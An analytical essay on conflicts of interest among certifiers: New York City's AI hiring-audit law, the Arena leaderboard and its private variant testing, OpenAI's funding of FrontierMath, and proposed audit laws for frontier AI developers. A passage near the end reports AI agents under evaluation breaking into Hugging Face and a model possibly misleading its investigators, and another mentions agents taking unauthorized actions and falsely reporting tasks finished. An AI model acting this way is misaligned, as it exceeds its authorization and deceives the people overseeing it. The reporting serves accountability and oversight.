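The same discretion makes the posted results hard to interpret. The reports that Wright and colleagues collected contained 386 impact ratios, 96% of them above 0.80. The software may really treat groups that evenly, or vendors may have adjusted it to clear the threshold. Employers with bad ratios may also have chosen not to post them, since a published ratio of 0.60 could be evidence in a discrimination suit that costs far more than the city's fines. This would resemble ratings shopping, except that an employer can withhold a bad result without seeking a second audit.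 New York has no back-checks like Gujarat's that could distinguish between these explanations.

### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits local governments, judged the city's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025 ineffective. DCWP depended mostly on complaints and received very few. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's 311 helpline about hiring software never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one test caller was advised to complain to the employer. Applicants who get a rejection email also usually don't know whether software was involved.

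DCWP had reviewed 32 companies that had posted audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and public posting. Nobody has established how many of the 17 were real violations. But these companies had at least tried to comply, and the review did not cover employers that had posted no audit.

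DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and lacked the resources to do much more than answer complaints. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, check that companies renew their audits each year, and consult the city's technology office, whose help it had largely ignored. It refused to study why so few people complained, to set up ways of finding violations without a complaint, or to investigate all 17 potential violations. The refusals matter more than the promises, because DCWP cannot rely on complaints to find violations when applicants don't know that software rejected them.

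The department has changed since then. Sam Levine, who ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, has been its commissioner for most of 2026. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that Levine has more money and staff, a new Research and Analytics Division, and an early focus that includes algorithmic decisions. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that his AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing city laws. The City Council has also ordered a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees, through the City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026).

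More staff could make it riskier to ignore the audit requirement. But none of these measures changes what an audit must calculate, and employers would still be the first to decide whether they need one. In August 2026, the Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, written by two lawyers who advise employers, still described enforcement as quiet but warned that this could change quickly if DCWP followed the Comptroller's advice.

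### Whether a narrow number is better than none

Employers have reasonable complaints about the law. They must answer for software that they did not build and usually cannot inspect. Whether the law covers a piece of software depends on both its technical features and how the employer uses it, so an honest employer can misjudge whether it has to comply. Publishing a poor ratio gives an employer no protection from lawsuits. The law also doesn't apply to employers whose recruiters read every application themselves. A company that replaced biased recruiters with somewhat less biased software would therefore have to publish a poor ratio, while a competitor that kept its biased recruiters would not have to disclose anything.

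Supporters of the law can argue that even a narrow measure is better than none. A rejected applicant sees only one decision and so cannot detect bias that shows up only across many. The ratio usually comes from decisions about real applicants, so it does not depend on a forecast as a credit rating does. Publication also lets outsiders check the audits. Employers had to post more than a certificate, whereas Enron's investors had no comparable figures from Andersen. As a result, Gerchick and colleagues could test how much the missing data mattered, and the Comptroller could find problems that DCWP had overlooked.

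People may read too much into a posted ratio. When the law took effect, some news outlets reported that companies would have to prove their software was free of bias, and Gerchick and colleagues found that employers and vendors had described the audits in similar terms. A ratio is useful to a researcher or lawyer who reads the notes about missing data. It is weak evidence for an applicant deciding whether to trust an employer, and the absence of a ratio is even weaker evidence.

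Illinois and Connecticut have regulated employers' use of AI without requiring bias audits. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect. Connecticut's rules, which take effect in October 2027, borrow from New York City's law but require written notices to applicants and employees instead of an audit. Courts there may consider whether an employer tested its software for bias when they judge a discrimination claim, so employers still have a reason to commission an honest audit.

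## AI leaderboards paid by the companies they rank

No law requires AI developers to have their models ranked, but leading developers routinely quote their position on Arena when they launch a model. Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, is a website where the public votes on AI models' answers. Anyone can read its leaderboard for free. Arena makes its money by selling evaluations, including to the companies it ranks.

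### How votes become scores

On Arena, a visitor types a question and two anonymous models answer it. The visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie, and only then sees the models' names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast after seeing the names don't count towards the ranking.

Ranking models by their share of wins would flatter any model that had met weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that also serves to rank sports players. It gives each AI model a strength, π, such that

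P(A beats B) = π_A / (π_A + π_B)

If A beats B in 60% of votes, A is 1.5 times as strong as B. If B also beats C in 60% of votes, A is 2.25 times as strong as C and should win 69% of votes against it, even if voters have never compared the two. Arena converts these strengths into scores on a scale like that used for chess ratings. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of votes, and a lead of 10 points means winning about 51%.

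### From university project to company

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started Arena in 2023 and turned it into a company in April 2025, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). That September it launched AI Evaluations, a paid service that analyses how the site's users respond to a customer's models. Annualized revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, reached $30 million by December and $100 million by June 2026.

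Reuters reported in January 2026 that Arena had raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion. In October it raised another $200 million at $3.1 billion, according to HedgeCo.Net's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). The venture capital firms Lightspeed and Khosla Ventures led the October round. Lightspeed is also a major investor in Anthropic, and Khosla was an early investor in OpenAI, so both firms have money in companies at the top of Arena's leaderboard.

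Arena is more like an audit firm that audits for free and makes its money from consulting for the same clients than like a rating agency under the issuer-pays model. Developers don't pay to be listed, and when LMArena announced the service it promised to evaluate every public model by the same method "regardless of any commercial interest". Arena's only direct competitor, Yupp, closed in March 2026, so a disappointed developer has nowhere similar to go. But few companies build leading models, so losing one as a customer could hurt Arena. Customers also pay by use, which ties Arena's growth to how actively developers test their models, as the investment research firm Sacra points out. Arena therefore has a financial reason to let them test as many versions as they like.

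### Private tests before release

The most detailed criticism of Arena, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025), dates from before Arena sold anything. It analysed 2 million votes on 243 models from 42 developers, covering January 2024 to April 2025. Eight of its 13 authors worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

Arena let developers test unreleased models on its site under code names. Singh and colleagues collected about 5,800 head-to-head contests between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. Meta had 27 private variants on the main site in March alone, just before it released its Llama 4 models, and another 16 on a separate leaderboard for questions about images. Google had ten on the main site and the small startup Reka had one, but the researchers found none from a university.

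A developer could see how each variant scored and release the one it preferred. Arena published a score only for the released model. This resembles ratings shopping by bond issuers, except that all the scores come from one certifier.

The ranked model can also differ from the one people can use, as happened with Meta's Llama 4. In April 2025, a version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta had tuned to please voters reached second place. The version Meta offered for download later ranked 32nd. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the entry was customized.

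Singh and colleagues also ran a live test in which they entered two identical copies of a small Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling Arena that they were the same. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

The identical copies each had a margin of error of about 21 points either way. Chance alone would put two such copies at least 17 points apart about a quarter of the time, so the result is not unusual. It shows how many places a developer can gain by chance if it is allowed to enter the same model twice and keep the better score. The 38-point gap between the two larger models is harder to attribute to chance and probably reflects a real difference in what voters liked.

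Developers who test models on the site receive users' questions as well as scores. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%. To test how useful such data might be, they trained three versions of a model, with Arena conversations making up 0%, 30% or 70% of the training material. They then compared each version with a small Llama model on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from Arena's users, with an AI model judging the answers. The win rate rose with the share of Arena data, from 23.5% to 42.7% to 49.9%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, both versions trained on Arena data did slightly worse than the one without it. The model seems to have learned to answer in ways that suit Arena's questions without becoming more knowledgeable.

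### How much the best of several scores exaggerates

Suppose a developer enters several equally good variants, so that only random error separates their scores. The best score will still be above the average, and the expected gap grows with the number of variants. The last column uses a standard deviation of 11 points, which the margins of error in the live test imply.

| Variants tested | Best score above average, in standard deviations | In Arena points |
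|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 | 6 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 17 |
| 27 | 2.0 | 22 |
| 50 | 2.2 | 25 |

A developer with 27 equally good variants could thus expect to gain about 22 points from luck, enough to overtake several rivals when scores are close. But Singh and colleagues summarize their simulation as showing a gain of about 100 points from just ten variants. That would require random error with a standard deviation of about 65 points, six times that in their own live test. The paper's main text gives a lower figure of about 50 points from 20 variants, which would require a standard deviation of about 27 points.

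The simulated gains are so large because the variants differed in quality as well as luck. Suppose their true scores have a standard deviation of 25 points and random error has one of 11. The combined standard deviation is about 27, and the best of 20 variants will seem to be 51 points above the average. About 43 of those points are real and 8 are luck. Further voting will remove the 8 points, but the 43 will remain because voters prefer that variant. A rival that enters only one model cannot select from several variants in this way, and may rank lower even if its models are better on average.

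### Arena's reply

In its rebuttal, *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena mainly disputed the size of the effect and the charge of favouritism. It did not deny that Meta had tested dozens of variants or that most of their scores had stayed private.

Arena's strongest objection to the 100-point gain was that the researchers had chosen the spread of the simulated scores arbitrarily. Arena itself estimated the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. That estimate is plausible, because with 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, random error has a standard deviation of about 6 points, so the best of 50 equal variants would score about 14 points too high. Arena added that any larger gain must come from a better model, and that a good benchmark should help developers find their best one. This is true if "better" means more popular with Arena's voters,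 but the most popular version may not be the one a developer releases to the public, as happened with Llama 4.

Arena replied that the margins of error for the identical copies overlapped and that the paper had left them out. The paper's May 2025 version includes them. Both sides agree that the gap between the copies' scores could be due to chance, but they disagree about whether a developer should be allowed to benefit from it.

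Arena denied giving large developers special treatment. It said that any developer could test as many variants as the site had room for, and that Cohere had tested nine that year, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. It also denied that the policy was secret, because in March 2024 it had published rules for testing unreleased models. But in the same reply it promised that a future version of the rules would "explicitly state" that developers may test several variants, which suggests that the old rules had not made this clear. A small developer that did not know this was allowed would probably have tested only one model.

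Arena also disputed the figures on data. It put open models' share of the votes at 40.9%, not 8.8%, and said the lower figure left out models such as Llama, which anyone can download but whose makers don't publish everything used to build them. The May version of the paper counts the two kinds separately, and together they come to 38.6%, close to Arena's number. The researchers had also found that on some days a single OpenAI or Google model took part in up to 34% of contests, compared with 3.3% for Reka. Arena replied that it shows the best models more often, whoever makes them, because users like them. It also objected to the training experiment because ArenaHard is a fixed test with an AI judge, so the result doesn't show that a model would gain as much with human voters. Singh and colleagues note that ArenaHard's results closely track Arena's rankings, but that might not hold for a model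 trained on Arena data.

### What Arena changed

Since September 2025, Arena has marked a model's score as preliminary if the model was on the site anonymously before its release, and it removes the mark after "enough fresh votes", according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*. Fresh votes reduce the exaggeration that comes from luck, by about half if half of a model's votes date from after its release. Arena first proposed a fixed threshold of 2,000 fresh votes, but only for developers that had tested more than ten models at once, so the rule it adopted is vaguer but covers more models.

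Arena also addressed the Llama 4 problem. Its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, requires a developer that wants a score before its model is generally available to confirm in writing that it will release the same model Arena tests. If the tested and released models turn out to differ, Arena takes the model off the leaderboard until it can test it again.

Singh and colleagues also found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in contests, although Arena listed only 47 as retired. This can distort the ranking because users' questions change. The share of questions in Russian, for example, rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. A model that stopped appearing before then still has a score based on different questions, and the Bradley-Terry formula treats votes on the old and new questions as equivalent. Arena now publishes a list of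 the models it retires.

Arena did not accept the researchers' main recommendations, which were to publish every variant's score and to set a public limit on private tests, such as three at a time. Developers may still test several variants and see the results privately. Arena has also become less open about its voting data. In mid-2025, LMArena promised in its *Chatbot Arena Policy* to release all the votes behind the public leaderboard so that outsiders could reproduce it. In the current policy, it promises to release only "portions" of the data.

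Nobody has shown that Arena raised a paying customer's score. The private tests that Singh and colleagues criticized took place months before Arena had a paid service, so fees cannot explain them. But at the time, Arena already depended on large developers for early access to the models its visitors wanted to try.

### OpenAI and the FrontierMath test

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, had a more direct financial tie to a company whose models it was measuring. In November 2024 it published FrontierMath, a test of hundreds of original, very hard mathematics problems. Existing models solved less than 2% of them. On December 20, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25%. The same day, Epoch added a line to its paper acknowledging OpenAI's support.

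OpenAI had commissioned 300 math problems from Epoch, owned them, and could see most of the questions and solutions. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known this. In January 2025, Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, said the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the arrangement until around the launch of o3. He said Epoch should have negotiated harder for permission to tell contributors. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems. There is no public evidence that it broke this promise, but outsiders could not check.

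Epoch then disclosed who owned the problems and who could see them, and it now states this alongside the test. It also set aside about 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI does not get. If a model did much better on the other problems than on these, that would suggest it had learned from the solutions. But with only 50 problems set aside, a gap of up to 13 percentage points could easily be chance for a model that solves about a quarter of the test.

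Epoch also runs the test itself. When OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025, Epoch found that it solved about 10% of the problems. The earlier figure could still be correct, because OpenAI had tested a different version of o3 with more computing power, and the set of problems had changed. But as with Llama 4, OpenAI's published score was for a model that the public could not use.

Other makers of AI tests also have commercial ties to developers. Scale AI, which publishes its own leaderboards, sells training data to the companies it ranks, and in June 2025 Meta bought 49% of Scale for about $14 billion. METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, does not accept payment from developers for its evaluations, although it has used free access and computing credits from them. An evaluator can avoid relying on such help by buying access to a released model like any other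 customer. But refusing fees leaves METR dependent on donors, and it examines far fewer models than Arena.

### What a vote can certify

A vote on Arena records that one person preferred one answer to another. People often ask questions they can't answer themselves, so many voters are in the position of Goldman's novice, except that they have two rival answers to compare. Voters can look up the facts first, but Arena doesn't require it.

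Suppose one model gives the right dose of a medicine in a plain sentence, and another gives the wrong dose in a well-organized, friendly answer. A quarter of voters notice the mistake and vote for the right answer. Of the rest, 70% choose the friendlier one, so the wrong answer gets 52.5% of the votes. Collecting 10,000 votes would reduce the margin of error to about one percentage point, which would make the wrong result look more certain without correcting it.

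Research on human ratings suggests this danger is real. Tom Hosking, Phil Blunsom and Max Bartolo reported in 2024 that people noticed fewer factual errors in answers that sounded more assertive. The same year, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues found that training a model on human approval could make it better at convincing people it was right without making it right more often. Their volunteers had only a few minutes to check each answer, but many of Arena's voters probably spend less.

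Arena corrects for some of the things that sway voters. In August 2024 LMSYS (2024), the research group that then ran the site, introduced a ranking that adjusts for the length of answers and for headings, bold text and lists. In May 2026 Arena also began correcting for voters' tendency to favour the answer on the left in one type of contest. Corrections like these work for features that a computer can count, but a confident tone is harder to measure, and no correction can make up for a voter's lack of knowledge.

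Votes are better evidence when people can judge the result themselves, for example whether an email has the right tone or a web page works. Votes on specialist questions can also be informative if specialists ask the questions, but Arena classes only 5.5% of its users' questions as expert-level and doesn't require the people who vote on those to be experts.

Arena has started to measure some kinds of dishonesty without relying on preference votes alone. In October 2026 it launched an Alignment Index, which ranks AI agents by how often they commit failures such as taking unauthorized actions or falsely reporting that a task is finished. The index uses records of real work, so it can count failures that a satisfied user never noticed. Many of the developers the index ranks are potential customers for Arena's paid evaluations.

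## Third-party audits of frontier AI developers

Arena ranks models by which answers people prefer, so its rankings don't measure whether a developer protects its most powerful models from theft or keeps its own safety promises. Outsiders can check those things only if they have access inside the company. From 2028, Illinois will require the largest developers to pay for such an inspection every year. California has passed two laws to regulate AI auditors, and Congress is considering a licensing system.

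### The laws and where they stand

Illinois was the first state to make these audits compulsory, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on July 6, 2026. It applies to companies that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each company must publish a framework that explains how it identifies and limits catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. From January 1, 2028, it must also hire a third party each year to audit its compliance.

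Two California laws of September 9, 2026, regulate auditors but don't require anyone to hire one. Senate Bill 813 (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026) gives a state agency until January 2028 to decide how it will designate expert auditors as independent verification organizations (IVOs). From January 2029, Assembly Bill 1405 (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026) allows only registered auditors to sell audits of the controls that a company needs to comply with state law on AI.

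In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill called the Great American AI Act. They introduced a version of its rules for frontier models on July 23, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Obernolte's office. The bill would require independent audits of large developers and ongoing assessments of the very largest by licensed IVOs. It would also override state laws on auditing AI developers, according to BillTrack50, so Illinois's audits might never begin. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. No AI bill had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

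The European Union's AI Act uses notified bodies, which are private certifiers that a national authority has approved, but their role in AI is limited. A company selling hiring software, for example, may certify its own compliance. Among the systems the Act itself lists, the main ones that may need a notified body are biometric, such as face recognition. The duties for listed systems were originally due in August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them to as late as December 2027. Frontier models do not go through notified bodies. The Commission supervises them itself, with advice from a panel of 60 independent experts appointed in June 2026.

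The five sets of rules compare as follows:

| | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who gets the full report | Who can punish the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Developer, if it wants an audit | Developer | Not specified | State agency, by ending the designation |
| California AB 1405 | Assessed party | Assessed party | Assessed party | State agency, by removal from the register |
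| Illinois | Developer | Developer | Developer | Nobody under the act |
| Great American AI Act draft | Developer, from licensed IVOs | Developer | Federal centre reviews the results | Federal centre, by revoking the licence |
| EU notified bodies | Assessed party | Assessed party | National authority, on request | National authority, by withdrawing approval |

### What the auditor would check

An Illinois auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law, describe any important departures and assess the company's internal controls. The auditor does not have to test a model or decide whether it is safe. The developer writes its own framework, including the point at which it will treat a model as dangerous, so a company with low standards can get a clean report by following them. Developers also have a reason to promise little, because the law can punish them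 for breaking their frameworks but not for writing vague ones.

This kind of audit can still be useful. If a company has promised to test every model for dangerous abilities before release, an auditor can look for the test results and their dates, which outsiders cannot do at present.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) describes an earlier version of the bill that would have created a state commission to write common standards, both minimum ones for complying with the law and advanced ones for exceeding it. The final law has no such commission. Instead, auditors who want to become IVOs will propose their own tests and methods for the agency to consider.

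Two IVOs might therefore reach different verdicts on the same model in good faith. A developer could study their published methods and hire the one whose tests it expected to pass, much as banks used the rating agencies' software before choosing which agency would rate a deal. It could also commission two audits and publish only the more favorable one, since SB 813 does not require it to disclose either.

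### Choosing and paying the auditor

SB 813 and the Illinois act both allow a developer to pay its auditor but prohibit fees that depend on the result. This rules out the most blatant bribes, but Andersen's and EY's audit fees did not depend on a favourable opinion either. An auditor who disappoints a client still risks losing next year's fee, and neither state's law prevents that.

The reputation argument is also weak in a market with so few clients. Suppose an auditor has five equally valuable clients and would lose the other four if it were caught giving one of them a false report. Under DeAngelo's inequality, the auditor profits from the false report if the chance of exposure is below 25%. With 101 such clients, the threshold would be 1%. Only a handful of companies are large enough to fall under the Illinois act, so a firm that specialises in auditing them will probably be much closer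 to the five-client case.

Fathom, the group that sponsored SB 813, praised the FRONTIER Act for creating a competitive marketplace of verifiers. Competition should bring in more auditors and lower prices. But when the assessed party chooses its assessor, competition can also reward leniency, as studies of New York's emissions-testing garages and of Fitch's growth suggest. To prevent that, the government would have to be willing to revoke licences.

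AB 1405 has the most detailed rules on conflicts of interest. An auditor may not audit a system that it helped to design or run, which would have ruled out some of Andersen's work on the Raptors. It also may not assign anyone who worked on the same matter for the client in the previous 12 months. Individual auditors may not seek a job with the client during the audit. An earlier version barred them from taking one for a year afterwards, but the final law lets them start talks as soon as the audit ends. The law also has no equivalent of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's rule on rotating lead partners.

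Accounting firms have an advantage over AI specialists because they have other clients to lose. A large firm caught giving a false report on a model could lose ordinary audits worth far more than the fee for that report. The *Financial Times* reported in June 2025 that Deloitte, EY and PwC were preparing to sell assurance services for AI.

But some of these firms also do other business with AI developers. PwC announced in 2024 that it would be the first company to resell OpenAI's business version of ChatGPT. A reseller has an interest in its supplier's reputation, even if it owns none of the supplier's shares. AB 1405 forbids business relationships that could reasonably be expected to impair an auditor's independence, but it treats licensed accountants as complying if they follow their profession's standards. If an accountant breaks the law, the agency must refer the case to the state accountancy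 board, which investigates under its existing procedures.

### Access and the redacted report

The Illinois act entitles auditors to see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the law. But the developer may forbid them to copy documents, restrict their note-taking and require them to read everything on its premises.

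These precautions are reasonable, because a leaked description of a company's security could help someone steal a model. But an auditor who leaves with few notes will have trouble showing later what the company disclosed. Investigators could reconstruct EY's search for PayEasy, Wirecard's supposed partner, only because EY had kept the emails and memos in its files. AB 1405 requires auditors to keep the documents that support their conclusions for ten years, but it does not cover audits of compliance with Illinois law.

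The Illinois auditor delivers its report to the developer. Within 30 days the developer must publish a summary and a copy of the report, which it may redact as needed to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency also get the redacted copy. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to the full report.

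The act does exempt full reports from public-records requests if officials obtain them, so legislators apparently expected that officials might, perhaps during a lawsuit. Ordinarily, though, only the developer and the auditor will know what the developer redacted, and the developer can bind the auditor to secrecy. If the auditor finds that a company skipped a safety test and the company redacts that finding as a trade secret, officials will have little basis for challenging the redaction.

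The AI developer Anthropic proposed better terms for this in June 2026, in a policy framework that the California committee quotes at length. An independent evaluator would publish its own review of the developer's risk report and state whether the redactions were appropriate. It would have to protect confidential information but would otherwise be largely free to criticise the company, including its conduct during the review. The evaluator could also examine the developer's most capable models, a right the Illinois act does not expressly guarantee.

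California's laws require even less disclosure than Illinois's. An auditor registered under AB 1405 must give its report to the client, but neither has to publish it or send it to the state. Under SB 813, IVOs must send the legislature annual reports that cover their methods and funding, but not their verdicts on particular models.

AB 1405 requires every report to list important gaps in the evidence or access the auditor received. A similar rule might have forced EY to write down that it had not heard from the bank that supposedly held Wirecard's money, though at first only the client would have read this.

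### Punishing a bad auditor

The penalties in the Illinois act apply to developers. They can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one, which is 0.2% and 0.6% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered. The act does not provide for licensing auditors, inspecting their work or barring them from practice. A report that describes how a company broke its own framework gives the attorney general evidence for a penalty, so the company has a reason to prefer an auditor who looks less closely.

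California's agency will be able to remove an auditor from the register, after giving it a chance to correct the problem, and must develop procedures for ending an IVO's designation. Under AB 1405, investigations start with a report of misconduct. New York City's experience with hiring software suggests that there will be few reports, since the people harmed by a bad audit usually won't have seen it. The auditor's own staff are the most likely source of reports, and the law protects them from retaliation. Neither California law creates a body that routinely inspects audits, as the PCAOB does with audits of listed companies.

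The Great American AI Act draft went further than either state. According to the California committee, a federal centre would have set the rules for IVOs, reviewed the results of their audits, disciplined those that broke the rules and referred developers to the attorney general. In the FRONTIER Act, an under secretary would license and oversee IVOs, and developers could face penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). Regulators would need enough staff to use these powers. A post on the forum LessWrong raises this concern in its title, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*.

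The draft also included a liability shield for IVOs, according to *A view from DC*, an article from the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists. A shield might persuade cautious firms to enter a new market. But certifiers have had such protection before, and the public has suffered from their mistakes. German law capped what EY could owe for a careless audit of Wirecard, and American courts long treated credit ratings as protected opinions.

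After Enron, John Coffee proposed a form of strict liability under which auditors would pay for false accounts even if they had not been careless, up to a multiple of what they earned from the client. Katja Langenbucher, whose *AI Gatekeepers* applies the reputation argument to AI auditors, argues against copying strict liability from finance.

A simple example supports that view. Suppose an auditor charges a developer $2 million a year, and each year there is a 1 in 200 chance of an accident that costs $1 billion. If the auditor were liable for the full cost, however careful it had been, it would owe an average of $5 million a year, more than twice its fee. It would also go bankrupt long before paying $1 billion. Capping its liability at ten times the fee, or $20 million, would reduce the average to $100,000 a year, which the auditor could insure against.

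Even with a cap, it would be hard to decide when an AI audit was false. A company that restates its accounts has admitted that the figures were wrong under known rules. But a model can cause an accident after an accurate audit, because the developer may have followed its framework exactly and still missed the danger. Auditors might respond to strict liability by refusing the work, much as rating agencies refused to let prospectuses quote their ratings in 2010. Developers would then be unable to buy the audits required by Illinois.

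The weaker alternative is to hold auditors liable for carelessness. Courts would still need to decide what a competent AI auditor does, but they could start with obvious failures, such as signing a report without looking at the test results. SB 813 covers only lawsuits against the company that developed or used the AI. In those lawsuits, the court may consider the company's audit if it met the state's standards, but may not treat it as conclusive. Even a lenient audit could therefore help the client in court.

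### METR's inquiry at OpenAI

No compulsory audit under these laws has taken place yet, but an inquiry at OpenAI illustrates the practical difficulties. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The nonprofit METR investigated what the agents had done and published a report in August.

METR does not take fees from developers, but OpenAI gave it about $400,000 in free computing credits, according to TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). METR needed the computing power to examine the records of about 1,200 agents, which had exchanged more than 70,000 messages. The work took six days instead of the planned two.

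METR could not keep the credits as income, so the credits gave it less reason to please OpenAI than a fee of the same size would have. But the inquiry still depended on OpenAI's cooperation, because no law required the company to supply credits or open its records. A company that disliked the direction of an inquiry could stop doing either.

The credits also paid for OpenAI's models. METR used one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, to read the records, and a version of that model had taken part in the break-in. The investigators could not rule out that the model had deliberately misled them. With its own budget, METR could have used a rival company's model to reread a sample, if OpenAI had agreed to let a competitor's system process its records.

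The Illinois act gives auditors a right to materials but does not address the cost of analysing them. A small audit firm that had to spend $400,000 on computing for one investigation would either charge the client for it or examine less material. Anthropic's June framework suggests government money or a pooled fund, so that evaluators would not depend on any one developer. Gujarat's experiment paid auditors from a central pool, but it also stopped factories from choosing their auditors. Anthropic's framework does not take that choice away from developers.

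### Levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 proposal, is meant to show outsiders how deep an audit went. Its lead author, Miles Brundage, used to run policy research at OpenAI. The proposal defines frontier AI auditing as third-party checks of a developer's safety and security claims, made with deep access to non-public information, and divides audits into four AI Assurance Levels.

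In a level 1 audit, auditors examine particular systems over a limited period and rely heavily on what the company provides. At level 2, they see more confidential information, depend less on the company's statements and examine how the whole organisation manages risk. The higher levels require increasingly strong evidence, and at level 4 checking is continuous and is meant to work even if the developer is trying to deceive the auditor. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a starting point for frontier developers in general and level 2 as the near-term goal for the most advanced.

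The levels address a weakness of the ordinary audit opinion, which looks the same however hard the auditor worked. If EY had been required to state that its evidence for Wirecard's cash balance was the word of Wirecard and its trustee, investors might have asked why. An Illinois audit would probably fall between levels 1 and 2 on this scale. The auditor examines the company's controls and confidential papers, but only once a year, and need not do any independent testing.

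The proposal's independence rules are meant to stop developers from controlling audit results. Auditors would disclose their financial ties to the companies they assess. Standard contracts would prevent a developer from narrowing an audit's scope or suppressing its findings. People would also have to wait before moving between an auditor and a developer. AB 1405 covers part of this, but it has no waiting period for auditors who go to work for a client and does not stop a client from keeping the report to itself.

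An auditor who would soften a finding to keep a client could also label a level 1 audit as level 2. The levels would mean little unless someone other than the client checked the auditor's work. Nobody yet knows how to do all of the work at level 4, where the auditor is supposed to detect deliberate deception.

### Whether standards must come first

Industry groups argue that governments are setting up an AI auditing profession before auditors have worked out how to do the job. In a letter opposing AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology associations called the market for AI auditing "virtually non-existent" and said it lacked standard procedures, rules of professional conduct and the resources for complicated audits. According to Citizen Portal, Laura Bennett, who testified for the Chamber, called the bill "premature" and warned that a register without clear standards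 would spread questionable audits and create distrust.

Illinois legislators heard similar complaints. CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports that John Curran, the Republican leader in the state senate, said he saw nothing in the bill to stop his next-door neighbour from being an auditor. Amendments then required auditors to show competence, including experience working with experts in frontier safety. Anthropic, which will be subject to the audits, was among those that sought the changes. The technology association TechNet still objected that private firms would make very subjective judgments without national standards or certification.

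The objection has some force. AB 1405 requires auditors to describe their methods and list their qualifications, but it does not require them to pass an examination. Once registered, they must print their registration number on all their advertising. The state will post a notice that registration is not an endorsement, but a customer who sees an official number on an advertisement may well take it as one.

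The usual reply is that standards develop through practice. Anthropic argued this in 2024, writing that nobody yet knew what AI systems should be tested against and that the way to find out was to "prototype such a regime and generate evidence about it". Financial auditing developed similarly. American laws passed in 1933 and 1934 required audits of companies selling securities to the public. The accounting profession did not make it standard practice for auditors to observe stock counts and write to a client's customers until 1939, after the drug company McKesson & Robbins had deceived its auditor by claiming to hold goods that did not exist.

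That history supports starting AI audits before the standards are complete, but it also shows that investors can lose money while auditors learn. Learning from early AI audits would be safer if officials could read them in full and compare them, but under the Illinois act and AB 1405 they generally cannot. An auditor who finds a better way to test a company's safeguards, or who misses something important, may never have to tell anyone but the client.

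The Chamber's position also makes standards harder to get. It objected to the commission that would have written them under an earlier version of SB 813, because it thought seven people could not know enough about every use of AI. It preferred to leave the job to established standards organisations, which can take years. SB 813 now provides for working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, which will report their findings to the legislature. In the meantime, AB 1405 requires auditors to follow recognised industry standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available".

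## What the cases share and where they differ

What a certifier lost when its errors came out had little to do with how large those errors were:

| Case | Who chose and paid the certifier | What it took on trust | How long errors stayed hidden | Who or what exposed them | What the certifier lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andersen at Enron | Enron | That outside investors' money was at risk | 4 years | Falling prices, the press, then Enron's own staff | Its whole business |
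| Subprime ratings | Issuing banks | Lenders' data on borrowers | 1–3 years for most | Mortgage defaults | About $2.4 billion in settlements (S&P and Moody's) |
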